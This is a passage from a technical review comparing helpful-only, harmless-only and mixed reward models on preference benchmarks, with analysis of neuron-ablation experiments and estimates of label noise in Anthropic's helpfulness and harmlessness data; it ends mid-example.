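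A reward model that always scored refusals higher, whatever the prompt, would therefore have an accuracy near 100% where refusing is right and near 0% where answering is right. One that always scored answers higher would show the reverse. The helpful-only and harmless-only models came close to these two patterns. If they had ignored the prompt, their accuracies on the safe and unsafe XSTest prompts should have added up to about 100%. The sums were 103% for the helpful-only models and 104% for the harmless-only models. The sum for the mixed models was 150%, so their scores clearly depended on what the user had asked.

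Preferring answers to refusals determines the choice in few of Anthropic's own pairs, so the 0.22% is not a more extreme version of Anthropic's 2022 result.

The harmless-only models also did badly on ordinary chat questions. They averaged 17.8% on the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and 15.9% on the hard ones, whereas the helpful-only models averaged 87.4% and 95.6%. Each pair compares a strong chatbot's answer with a weaker one's. In the easy group, for example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answers and Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot, wrote the worse ones. A preference for refusals therefore doesn't directly explain the low scores. The harmless-only models apparently gave higher scores to answers that offered the user less.

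Length seems to account for much of this. On RewardBench's length-matched pairs, which also come from AlpacaEval, the harmless-only models reached 37.5%, still below chance but more than twice their score on the other two groups. Scores also varied with the base model. Harmless-only models built on GPT-2 scored 7% to 8% on the easy pairs, compared with 22% to 35% for those built on SmolLM2.

### Instruction-following pairs that reverse the pattern

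Helpful-only models did much worse than harmless-only models on four groups from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following. If helpfulness and harmlessness were simply opposed, the helpful-only models should have done better on every helpfulness test.

| LLMBar group | Source of the wrong response | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | An answer to a closely related instruction | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
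| GPTInst | An answer to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 | 22.8% | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| GPTOut | GPT-4, when told to be unhelpful | 40.7% | 63.7% | 43.4% |
| Manual | A trick pair that people put together by hand | 20.7% | 65.5% | 20.9% |
| Natural | Ordinary pairs with no trick | 61.4% | 44.4% | 57.2% |

The wrong response in the first four groups usually looks good but answers a different request. Someone might ask how to keep a pot of basil alive on a windowsill and get a well-organised guide to growing basil in a garden bed.

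Tanwar and Atanasova attribute this to harmlessness training, which they say makes a reward model more robust to deceptive or adversarial material. The red-team conversations are full of attempts to manipulate the assistant, so a model trained on them might have learned to distrust responses that are only superficially helpful. They also cite three groups in RewardBench 2 where the harmless-only models did better: Focus (37.3% against 20.6%), Factuality (32.5% against 27.7%) and Precise Instruction Following (26.3% against 23.3%). Only the first gap is large. On Precise Instruction Following, which has 160 items with constraints such as avoiding a certain letter, both kinds of model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

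A simpler explanation is that the harmless-only models tended to give the less elaborate response a higher reward here too. This would lead to low scores on AlpacaEval, where the more elaborate response is usually right, and high scores on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where the more elaborate response is often wrong. This explanation doesn't require the models to have detected that the garden-bed guide answered the wrong question.

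Several results favour this second explanation. The harmless-only models were below chance on LLMBar's natural pairs, where a model that could tell good answers from superficially good ones should have done well. They scored 50.1% on RM-Bench's chat questions, where the wrong response contains a planted factual error and every style of right response meets every style of wrong one. A preference for plainer answers gains little there, and the advantage disappeared. (Models this small may simply not know the facts, so this result is weaker evidence than the natural pairs.)

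The mixed models had trained on all the same red-team data, but their scores on the adversarial pairs were within 3 points of the helpful-only models' scores. If harmlessness training taught a general tendency to mark down misleading answers, some of it should have carried over to the mixed models. Tanwar and Atanasova could reply that the mixed models identified these as ordinary requests and scored them accordingly, but then the tendency would be limited to red-team prompts.

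Lambert and colleagues found the same weakness in much stronger reward models, so the helpful-only models' low scores are not unique to helpfulness training. Starling-RM-34B, for example, got 91.0% on LLMBar's natural pairs but 31.3% on the Neighbor group and 39.1% on GPTInst. Most reward models of that period seem to have favored polish over relevance.

The GPTOut group has only 47 pairs and Manual has 46, so random guessing on either would usually score between about 36% and 64%. Averaging over 18 models doesn't reduce this noise much, because they all judged the same pairs. The Neighbor result, a difference of 51 points on 134 pairs, is the most reliable. Testing the models on pairs whose right and wrong responses had the same length and polish would show whether the harmless-only models had any real advantage.

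### What mixing cost

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both kinds of comparison causes interference, because their mixed models often did worse than the models trained on one kind. The most direct evidence is accuracy on Anthropic's held-out comparisons, where each model faces the kind or kinds of data it trained on:

| Base model | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Mixed, relative to the mean of the other two |
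|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | −6.1 points |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | −4.0 points |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | −1.0 points |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | −4.8 points |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | −3.5 points |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | −5.9 points |

All six mixed models trailed. In the SmolLM2 family, the accuracy lost to mixing shrank steadily with size and nearly disappeared at 1.7 billion parameters, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that larger reward models lose less from mixing. The GPT-2 family does not show this trend, because its largest model lost the most. That figure is the least reliable in the table, since the three runs of the mixed GPT-2 large model varied several times as much as those of any other mixed model. One poor run could account for much of the difference. Excluding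 that model leaves only two sizes of GPT-2, which are too few to establish a trend.

As in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, some of the loss may come from training the mixed models on each label once instead of twice.

Compared with models trained on one kind of comparison, the mixed models lost accuracy almost entirely on the harmlessness benchmarks. Over the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50.3% and the helpful-only models 51.3%. Over the 8 harmlessness tests, the mixed models averaged 60.6% and the harmless-only models 70.8%. The training data had nearly three helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, so it isn't surprising that the mixed models ended up closer to the helpful-only ones.

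The 10-point gap on harmlessness also overstates the harmless-only models' skill. Six of the eight tests reward refusing or giving a harmless reply, so a model that always ranked the refusal first would average about 75%. If the two XSTest groups count equally, the mixed models scored 75.0%, the harmless-only models 52.2% and the helpful-only models 51.4%. The mixed SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters ranked the refusal first for 98.1% of the unsafe prompts and the answer first for 68.1% of the safe ones. The figures for its harmless-only counterpart were 99.8% and 4.4%. The mixed model is much closer to what a developer wants, despite being 1.7 points behind on the unsafe prompts.

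The mixed models chose the refusal for only 41.6% of dangerous requests and the harmless reply for 31.2% of the Do Not Answer prompts, both below chance. Larger SmolLM2 models again did better, with accuracy on dangerous requests rising from 15.3% to 35.7% and then 69.0%. The GPT-2 models scored 37.7%, 47.3% and 44.3%.

Tanwar and Atanasova also measure what they call behavioural retention. They take the test items that either the helpful-only or the harmless-only model got right and calculate the share that the mixed model also got right. Retention averaged about 57% on the helpfulness tests and 62% on the harmlessness tests, which they regard as low.

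This measure puts the mixed models at a disadvantage. On XSTest, the harmless-only model gets almost all the unsafe prompts right and the helpful-only model gets almost all the safe ones right, though neither distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones. Together they cover nearly every prompt, so retention is roughly the mixed model's own accuracy. Retention was 86% on the unsafe prompts and 68% on the safe ones, close to the mixed model's accuracies of 86.1% and 63.9%. Even three models that all guessed at random would show a retention of 50% on pairs.

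Where a mixed model and a single-kind model both ranked a pair correctly, the mixed model's scores were closer to zero. Bai and colleagues' mixed models were also under-confident. Conflicting labels could cause this, but so could the shorter training, since a second pass through the same pairs tends to push the two scores in each pair further apart.

### Removing the most active neurons

The second half of the study looks for where the two objectives overlap among the models' neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a layer's feed-forward block, which processes each word position separately. For a given text, each neuron produces a number called its activation.

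Tanwar and Atanasova ran Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons through a helpful-only model, averaged each neuron's activation, and labelled the top 10% as helpfulness neurons. They did the same with harmlessness comparisons and a harmless-only model. Then they removed the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero and ran the benchmarks again. Most of the selected neurons were in the later layers. To check the selection method, they also removed neurons chosen at random and neurons whose activation had changed most during reward-model training. Removing the most active neurons generally reduced accuracy on Anthropic's test data the most.

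Without its harmlessness neurons, the average harmless-only model lost about 13 points on the harmlessness tests and gained about 1 point on the helpfulness tests. Without its helpfulness neurons, the average helpful-only model lost 7 points on the helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on the harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons supports its own objective and inhibits the other.

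Removing the most active tenth of a model's neurons makes its scores more random, which moves its accuracy towards chance. This explains the gains, because a model that starts below chance will appear to improve. The helpful-only models' accuracy on dangerous requests rose from 0.2% to about 14%, while their accuracy on safe XSTest prompts fell from 91.4% to about 70%. On all eight harmlessness tests, removal moved both the helpful-only and the harmless-only averages closer to chance. The same shift appears on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where removing helpfulness neurons raised the helpful-only models' accuracy by 6 to 12 points even though those pairs test helpfulness.

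The procedure lowered the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 models on Anthropic's held-out data from about 74% to between 48% and 52%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. The GPT-2 large models lost only about 4 points on the same data, which Tanwar and Atanasova attribute to a peculiarity of that base model.

The results also depended on how the researchers removed the neurons. Accuracy on Anthropic's data ranged from 48% to 68% across models when they set the neurons to zero, and from 6.7% to 79.4% when they used the neurons' average activation instead. An effect that depends so heavily on the replacement value is hard to attribute to the neurons' role in judging helpfulness or harm.

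Choosing neurons by average activation is also a problem, because a neuron that is highly active for both preferred and rejected responses may not help the reward model separate them. Tanwar and Atanasova found that activations differed very little between the two kinds of response, and infer that the same neurons process both. The small difference also means that their selection may include many neurons that any English conversation would activate.

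### Neurons that both kinds of model use

The helpfulness neurons and the harmlessness neurons overlapped by about 50%. Two random sets, each containing 10% of all neurons, would overlap by about 10%. But the helpfulness and harmlessness neurons are both concentrated in the later layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If both sets lay entirely in the last third of the model, they would overlap by about 30% by chance alone.

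An overlap of 50% is well above either figure, though it needn't come from anything the models learned about helpfulness or harm. The two models started from the same base model, whose most active neurons probably stayed active through both kinds of training. The mixed model trained on both kinds of data, yet it retained only about 55% of the neurons found in the single-kind models. The helpfulness and harmlessness models therefore shared almost as many top neurons with each other as each did with the mixed model, even though they judged refusals in nearly opposite ways.

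Tanwar and Atanasova then divided the neurons into those selected in both models, those selected only in the helpful-only model, and those selected only in the harmless-only model. They removed each group from the mixed model.

| Neurons removed from the mixed model | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
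| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons make up about 4.75% of all neurons and the other two groups a little over 5% each, so group size does not explain why silencing the shared neurons has a much greater effect. The reason may be that neurons ranking in the top tenth for two models are likely to be among the most active of all, so silencing them disturbs the model most. The changes again suggest general damage, because the mixed model lost 21 to 25 points on three groups that call for a refusal, where it had been doing well, and gained 4 to 15 points on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, where it had been below chance.

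Removing the harmlessness-only neurons had a smaller effect. The mixed model's accuracy rose by about 10 points on RM-Bench's safe prompts and by 6 on XSTest's, and fell by about 5 points on the corresponding unsafe prompts. This effect is harder to dismiss because the model was already above chance on the safe prompts and moved further from it. The most likely explanation is that these neurons make refusals score higher, whatever the prompt.

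The last experiment replaces activations instead of deleting them. The researchers ran the test items through a helpful-only model, recorded the activations of the shared neurons, and copied them into the same neurons of the mixed model as it processed the same text. They repeated this with activations from a harmless-only model and checked whether the mixed model's accuracy moved in the same direction both times. The score, averaged over the models, ranges from −1, if the two sets of activations always move accuracy in opposite directions, to +1, if they always move it in the same direction.

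On the harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, which corresponds to opposite effects in about three cases out of four. Randomly chosen control neurons averaged +0.37, and neurons that only one kind of model used averaged +0.38. The opposite effects therefore came specifically through the shared neurons, which is the study's best evidence that the two objectives compete for the same parts of a model. The main weakness of the removal experiments doesn't apply here, because general damage would tend to move accuracy in the same direction both times.

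The shared neurons averaged −0.04 on the helpfulness tests, so their effects there were not consistently opposite. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, all the models showed opposite effects, but on the dangerous requests the score was exactly zero. The measure records only the direction of a change, so a tenth of a point counts as much as 20 points. It therefore can't show how much of the mixed models' lost accuracy the shared neurons explain.

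The opposition on harmlessness tests may also come from how the models treat refusals, rather than from a broader conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Those tests mostly compare refusals with answers, and the helpful-only and harmless-only models have opposite preferences between the two. Shared neurons that encode a preference for or against refusing would produce the same score of −0.50. Tests that compare two safe responses of different quality, or two refusals of which only one explains the danger, could show whether the conflict is over refusing or over harm.

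Tanwar and Atanasova suggest extending the analysis to larger models and to training methods that use fewer resources, such as LoRA. Testing larger models is more pressing, because mixing lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model's score on Anthropic's data by only about 1 point. If competition for shared neurons causes the drop, larger models should either share fewer of them or show weaker opposition when activations are copied in.

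## Why the reported accuracies differ

The reported cross-dataset accuracies range from 0.2% to about 74%, on tests where random guessing would score 50%. The table lists the helpful-only models first, then the harmless-only ones. Each group ends with the Meta model closest to that type, although neither Meta model was trained on only one kind of comparison. Where the table gives a range, it spans the averages for several groups of test items.

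| Model | Training comparisons | Only one kind? | Test | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only, Bai and colleagues | Anthropic helpfulness | Yes | Anthropic harmlessness | Far below 50%; plotted only | 50% |
| Helpful-only, Kundu and colleagues | Anthropic helpfulness | Yes | 500 agreed harmlessness pairs | Below the mixed model; plotted only | 50% |
| SteamSHP-XL, tested by Touvron and colleagues | Reddit votes, Anthropic helpfulness | Yes | Anthropic harmlessness | 34.2% | 50% |
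| Same | Same | Yes | Meta safety | 43.8% | 50% |
| SteamSHP-XL, tested by Lambert and colleagues | Same | Yes | Anthropic harmlessness | 38.4% | 50% |
| Same | Same | Yes | RewardBench, harmless reply right | 3.0–20.1% | 50% |
| SteamSHP-Large | Same | Yes | Anthropic harmlessness | 37.9% | 50% |
| Beaver reward model | Safe RLHF helpfulness labels | Yes | Anthropic harmlessness | 38.0% | 50% |
| Same | Same | Yes | RewardBench, harmless reply right | 3.0–28.0% | 50% |
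| Helpful-only, Siththaranjan and colleagues | Anthropic pairs, some relabelled by GPT-3.5 | Yes | 187 safe-or-harmful pairs | 47.6% | 50% |
| Helpful-only, Tanwar and Atanasova | Anthropic helpfulness | Yes | RewardBench and RM-Bench, harmless reply right | 0.2–18.7% | 50% |
| Same | Same | Yes | RewardBench 2 safety | 11.1% | 25% |
| Llama 2 Helpfulness | Helpfulness plus safety data | No | Anthropic harmlessness | 71.0% | 50% |
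| Same | Same | No | Meta safety | 62.8% | 50% |
| Harmless-only, Bai and colleagues | Anthropic harmlessness | Yes | Anthropic helpfulness | Far below 50%; plotted only | 50% |
| Harmless-only, Siththaranjan and colleagues | Anthropic pairs, many relabelled by GPT-3.5 | Yes | Anthropic helpfulness | 49.5% | 50% |
| Harmless-only, Tanwar and Atanasova | Anthropic harmlessness | Yes | RewardBench, ordinary chat | 15.9–47.5% | 50% |
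| Same | Same | Yes | RewardBench, hard chat | 44.4–74.3% | 50% |
| Same | Same | Yes | RewardBench, mathematics | 47.5% | 50% |
| Same | Same | Yes | RM-Bench chat | 50.1% | 50% |
| Same | Same | Yes | RewardBench 2, four groups | 26.3–37.3% | 25% |
| Same | Same | Yes | Safe prompts, answer right | 5.8–11.6% | 50% |
| Beaver cost model | Safe RLHF harm labels | Yes, with extra safe/unsafe labels | Anthropic helpfulness | 54.6% | 50% |
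| Same | Same | Same | Safe prompts, answer right | 35.2% | 50% |
| Llama 2 Safety | Safety plus about 10% helpfulness | No | Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4% | 50% |
| Same | Same | No | Meta helpfulness | 56.2% | 50% |

The Open Assistant, UltraRM and RM-Gemma models are missing because their training data may have included harmlessness comparisons.

### Purity of the training data

Llama 2's Helpfulness model scored 71.0% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, while SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2%. The Llama 2 model's training data included safety comparisons, probably including some from Anthropic's dataset, and SteamSHP-XL's did not.

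The two models differ in many other ways. Touvron and colleagues describe SteamSHP-XL as built on FLAN-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. Their own reward model started from a Llama 2 chat model that had already been trained on written refusals, and Llama 2 models have up to 70 billion parameters. Meta also trained on far more comparisons. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the 37-point gap, though, because Anthropic's helpful-only models stayed below chance even at 52 billion parameters.

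Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of training on only one kind of comparison. Bai and colleagues replaced 10% of a large model's training data with the kind it lacked, keeping the total number of comparisons the same, and most of the lost accuracy returned. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models preferred the refusal for 11.5% of unsafe XSTest prompts, while models trained on both kinds of comparison from the same base models did so for 86.1%. The mixed models also trained on more comparisons, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise from far below chance to far above it.

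Including a small share of helpfulness comparisons improved Meta's Safety model less than it improved Anthropic's model. The Safety model got 55.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, possibly because little of its helpfulness data resembled the test. Anthropic's 122,387 helpfulness comparisons made up about 4% of the helpfulness data available to Meta. If Meta sampled evenly, about 700 of the Safety model's roughly 16,000 helpfulness comparisons came from Anthropic, whereas all 4,200 did in Anthropic's experiment.

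### Form of the test pairs

Lambert and colleagues measured SteamSHP-XL's accuracy at 38.4% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and 3.0% on RewardBench's dangerous requests. Both scores come from the same model, so its training can't explain the difference, but the tests differ in more than one way. Anthropic's pairs come from conversations averaging three turns, and a single worker labeled each pair. RewardBench uses single requests, and each pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer that a person has checked.

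Noisy labels limit how low a reward model can score as well as how high. *RewardBench* puts the maximum accuracy on older preference test sets, including Anthropic's, at 60% to 70% because people disagree about the labels. Meta's Safety model scored somewhat higher on the harmlessness pairs, at 74.7%. A model that chose the opposite response in every pair would still score 25.3%.

SteamSHP-XL's 38.4% is about halfway from chance to that level, and the 34.2% that Meta measured is about two thirds of the way. Across the four RewardBench groups where the harmless reply is correct, SteamSHP-XL averaged about 12%, or three quarters of the way from chance to zero. On this scale, the results of the two tests are much closer than the raw percentages are. The remaining difference is probably because the less harmful response in Anthropic's pairs is seldom a clear refusal.

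### Origin of the prompts

The Beaver reward model scored 38.0% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and SteamSHP-XL scored 38.4%, even though Beaver's training data included harmful requests and SteamSHP-XL's included few, if any.

Familiar prompts may still have helped the Beaver model. Its annotators, unlike Anthropic's workers, judged helpfulness without regard to harm, and this difference could have lowered its score enough to hide the benefit. The models also differ in size, with 7 billion parameters against 3 billion.

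Another pair of rows suggests that the training prompts matter more. Siththaranjan and colleagues' helpful-only model apparently trained on both ordinary and red-team prompts, and got 47.6% on pairs of one safe and one harmful response. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models trained only on ordinary prompts and got between 0.2% and 18.7% on similar pairs. However, the test items differ, and so do the base models. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, which is about four times the size of Tanwar and Atanasova's largest model. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, supplied the helpfulness labels for the red-team prompts. It may have been less likely to label a harmful response as the more helpful one, which would have taught the reward model some harmlessness.

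The best evidence that prompts matter comes from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who changed the type of prompt but kept the labelling criterion the same. Accuracy fell from between 64% and 68% to about 54%, so unfamiliar prompts alone can bring a model close to chance. The accuracies of 38% and 3% are well below chance and need a further cause, such as a learned rule that favours the wrong response.

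### Model size and prior training

Two of Tanwar and Atanasova's base models, GPT-2 medium and the middle SmolLM2, are almost the same size, at 355 and 360 million parameters. Trained on the same harmlessness comparisons, they produced very different reward models:

| Helpfulness test | GPT-2 medium, harmless-only | SmolLM2 360M, harmless-only |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics | 76.4% | 18.9% |
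| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 6.7% | 34.7% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus (chance 25%) | 46.3% | 26.6% |

The mathematics result is the most striking because one model scores far above chance and the other far below. Both scores may have little to do with mathematics, since the test pairs a person's correct solution with a wrong one from a language model, and a preference for either style of writing would produce a score far from 50%. The two base models differ in both architecture and training text, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Random variation between training runs is too small to explain a gap of 57 points.

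Size had a more regular effect on the helpful-only models. On RM-Bench's unsafe prompts, their accuracy fell with increasing model size, from 16.6% to 8.8% to 4.6% for SmolLM2 and from 10.7% to 5.1% to 4.2% for GPT-2. On the safe prompts, where answering is right, it rose from 86.6% to 97.5% for SmolLM2 and from 86.7% to 94.5% for GPT-2. The larger models preferred the answer more consistently on both kinds of prompt. The models in each family differ mainly in size, although their pretraining may also have varied.

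Mixed models do the reverse and generally lose less accuracy as they grow. A larger model is probably better at learning when each rule applies, but it needs examples of both. Kundu and colleagues' results also suggest that size matters less than what the model learns from the labels. Their smaller models trained on "good for humanity" principles did fairly well on harmlessness comparisons, even though only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could reliably recognise statements that express, for example, a desire for power.

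### Helpful-only and harmless-only models fail differently

All four helpful-only models with results on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs scored below chance: Anthropic's own, the two SteamSHP models and the Beaver reward model. Of the three harmless-only models tested on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, Anthropic's scored below chance, and the other two got 49.5% and 54.6%.

The benchmark results are similar. In the Copenhagen study, the helpful-only models averaged 10% on the five two-response tests where the harmless reply is right. The harmless-only models averaged 43.9% on the 17 helpfulness tests, about the same as guessing, which would average about 44% because four of the tests have a chance level of 25%. But their accuracy varied widely between tests. Weighted by the number of pairs, as in *RewardBench*, it was about 27% on ordinary chat and 62% on hard chat.

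In most tests with red-team prompts, the two responses probably differ mainly in whether they do what the user asked. Helpfulness training rewards doing so, which leads a helpful-only model to score the wrong response higher again and again. Ordinary questions give a harmless-only model no such cue. Neither answer to a question about a basil plant, for example, is dangerous, so the model's accuracy depends on whatever else it learned from red-team pairs, such as a preference for short or plain responses. Responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data average 46 tokens (word fragments), against 88 in its helpfulness data. A preference for short responses can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the test. On safe prompts that sound alarming, the responses again differ in whether they do what the user asked, and harmless-only models score far below chance.

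The asymmetry on Anthropic's pairs may partly reflect which harmless-only models researchers tested. The two that did not score below chance were trained on harm labels for the same kinds of prompts as the helpfulness labels, and the Beaver cost model also used extra safety labels. Only Anthropic has reported how harmless-only models trained solely on its red-team conversations score on its helpfulness pairs.

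### Anthropic's 2022 result and the 49.5%

Bai et al. and Siththaranjan et al. both started from Anthropic's data, but Bai et al.'s harmless-only models scored far below chance on helpfulness pairs, while Siththaranjan et al.'s scored at chance. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, but only some of them can be tested with the published results.

| Difference | 2022 experiment | 2023 experiment | Do published results test it? |
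|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | First two rounds of data | Public test set, probably all three rounds | Yes; it can't explain the gap |
| Model size | 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 7 billion | Partly; 7 billion is within the 2022 range |
| Prompts and labels | Red-team prompts, human labels | Both kinds of prompt, about three quarters of labels from GPT-3.5 | Only indirectly |
| Amount of data | 42,000 comparisons | Probably about 81,000, used twice | No |
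| Earlier preference training | Millions of comparisons from websites | None reported | No |
| Training method | Ordinary fine-tuning | LoRA | No |

The public test set probably includes pairs from the last round, where the responses are better and so harder to rank, and harder pairs pull accuracy towards 50%. But that round supplied only about 19% of the helpfulness data. If accuracy on the older pairs were 40%, accuracy on the newer ones would have to be about 91% to give 49.5% overall, and Anthropic's final mixed model reached only 67% on pairs from that round.

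The change of prompts and labels is the most likely explanation. Training on red-team pairs may lower helpfulness accuracy below chance, and training on GPT-3.5's labels for ordinary questions may raise it again, especially since GPT-3.5 was told to count unhelpful responses as a kind of harm. Tanwar and Atanasova's results are consistent with this, because their harmless-only models were trained on the original labels and were only 27% accurate on ordinary chat. However, their models were much smaller, and the benchmark's pairs are far more uneven in quality than Anthropic's.

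Anthropic's earlier round of preference training should have raised helpfulness accuracy, but it may instead have lowered it by giving the models a single strong measure of answer quality, which the red-team labels then reversed. Nobody has published the comparison that would show which happened.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on Anthropic's original labels before they relabelled the data, and they released their code. Training Llama 2 7B on only the original harmlessness labels, and testing it on the same helpfulness pairs, would separate the effect of relabelling from that of the model and the training method. A score near 49.5% would rule out relabelling as the main cause, and a score far below that would largely resolve the conflict.

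## How much opposition an accuracy below chance implies

Touvron and colleagues found that SteamSHP-XL, a helpful-only model, ranked 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs correctly. This figure measures how often the model's choices match human labels. Both contain mistakes, so the actual share of pairs in which the more helpful response is also the less harmful one could differ from 34.2%. Estimating that share requires assumptions about those mistakes.

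### From accuracy to correlation

For each pair, let L be +1 if the labeller preferred the first response and −1 if they preferred the second. Let M record the model's choice in the same way. The product L × M is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they don't. If the responses appear in random order, L and M both average zero, and their correlation is the average of this product. A model with accuracy A agrees with the label in a share A of the pairs and disagrees in the rest, so

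correlation = A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1

An accuracy of 50% gives a correlation of 0, and SteamSHP-XL's 34.2% gives −0.32.

Now suppose that every pair has a right answer about which response is more helpful and a right answer about which is less harmful. Let ρ be the correlation between these two right answers. The model gets the first wrong at a rate e_model, and the labellers get the second wrong at a rate e_label. Each mistake turns +1 into −1 or the reverse, so a judge who errs at rate e preserves only 1 − 2e of the signal on average. If the mistakes are random and independent,

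2A − 1 = ρ × (1 − 2e_model) × (1 − 2e_label)

Mistakes pull the measured correlation towards zero, so the true correlation must be stronger. The two right answers agree on a share (1 + ρ) / 2 of the pairs. If SteamSHP-XL were a perfect judge of helpfulness, its 34.2% would imply the following:

| Share of harmlessness labels that are right | True correlation ρ | Pairs on which helpfulness and harmlessness agree |
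|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.32 | 34% |
| 90% | −0.40 | 30% |
| 80% | −0.53 | 24% |
| 74.7% | −0.64 | 18% |

The last row uses the accuracy of Meta's Safety model on the same pairs. If mistakes in the labels are random, even a perfect judge of harm matches the labels only as often as the labels are right. The labels must therefore be right at least as often as the Safety model matches them.

SteamSHP-XL isn't a perfect judge of helpfulness, since it got 66.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Suppose that it judges helpfulness equally well on red-team prompts, and that both sets of labels are equally accurate. The accuracy of the labels then cancels out:

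ρ = (2 × 0.342 − 1) / (2 × 0.668 − 1) = −0.94

Helpfulness and harmlessness would then agree on only 3% of the pairs. The same calculation for the Beaver reward model, which scored 38.0% and 57.2% in *RewardBench*, gives −1.67. No correlation can be below −1, so at least one of the assumptions must be false for that model.

The most doubtful assumption is that the model's mistakes are random. A model that rewards compliance may often rank two ordinary answers incorrectly but reliably rank the compliant response to a red-team prompt higher. Its choices on red-team prompts would then be more consistent than its helpfulness accuracy suggests. This also makes the 3% for SteamSHP-XL unreliable.

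### How accurate the labels are

Bai and colleagues checked how well the workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, but Anthropic didn't select workers by the quality of their labels. Agreement between the workers and Anthropic's researchers was measured only afterwards, and was about 63% on some 320 pairs. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 75.5% of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63.

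This sample may make the labels look worse than they are. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unrepresentative, because their reward models were several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. They also found that the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' labels. Random mistakes by the workers would explain this, because training on many labels averages out some of those mistakes.

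Later audits also found many doubtful labels. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), three members of the research group relabelled 80 helpfulness pairs and 80 harmlessness pairs. By majority vote, they reversed the original label in 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. The reversals therefore make up at least a third of the pairs where they favoured one response. Their agreement with one another was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

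Even some apparent labeling mistakes are debatable. In one example that Yeh and colleagues call a clear error, the user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks whether the assistant would recommend "any others". The worker preferred a response that offers to invent a custom board game over one that suggests other activities, such as dancing or hiking. The worker may have thought that the user wanted more board games.

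GPT-4 disagreed with the harmlessness labels more often than with the helpfulness labels. *Elephant in the Room* used GPT-4 to judge each of Anthropic's test pairs four times. On the harmlessness test set, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 799 pairs and disagreed on 485, an agreement rate of 62%. That rate excludes another 903 pairs that were set aside as toxic because even the preferred response was harmful. On the helpfulness test set from the same round of data, GPT-4 agreed on 1,706 pairs and disagreed on 539, a rate of 76%.

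The 62% isn't a direct estimate of label accuracy, because GPT-4 was instructed to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the workers had considered only harm. When GPT-4 preferred a useful answer to a line of nonsense, the original label could still have been right about which response was less harmful.

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared Anthropic's labels with the choices of GPT-4 Turbo and the later Open Assistant reward model, which had been trained on those labels. The reward model disagreed with 26% of the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 86% of the labels that the reward model matched both before and after training on Anthropic's data, but with only 34% of those that the reward model disagreed with both times.

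Revel and colleagues infer that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the workers'. Ordinary labelling mistakes would produce the same pattern, though, since two accurate models will both tend to contradict a wrong label.

Under that simpler explanation, their results give a rough estimate of label accuracy. Combining all their groups of pairs, the reward model agreed with the labels 74% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them about 70% of the time, and the two models agreed with each other about 77% of the time. (This assumes that GPT-4 Turbo favoured one response in every pair.) The corresponding correlations are 0.48, 0.41 and 0.53. If all three judges make independent mistakes, then

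(1 − 2e_label)² = 0.48 × 0.41 / 0.53

and the labels are right about 80% of the time. Shared tastes between the two models, such as a liking for eloquent answers, would make this estimate too low. The reward model had trained on these same pairs, so it may have memorised some wrong labels, which would make the estimate too high. The figure also combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

### When mistakes are not random

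*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) models label noise as random reversals, as the formula above does. Adding reversals to Anthropic's dataset pushed reward models' predictions towards 50% faster than in most of the other datasets tested, which suggests that its labels were already noisier. But the two responses in each of its pairs are also more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another of the datasets tested, and people may disagree more about similar responses.

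Mistakes are probably not spread evenly, since the Safety model's accuracy on Meta's safety pairs fell from 94.3% for the clearest preferences to 55.3% for the closest. Correcting with a single average error rate can therefore greatly exaggerate the opposition.

Imagine a test in which half of the pairs are clear and half are close:

- In the clear pairs, the labels are always right, and the more helpful response is always the more harmful one.
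- In the close pairs, the labels are coin flips, and the more helpful response is always the less harmful one.

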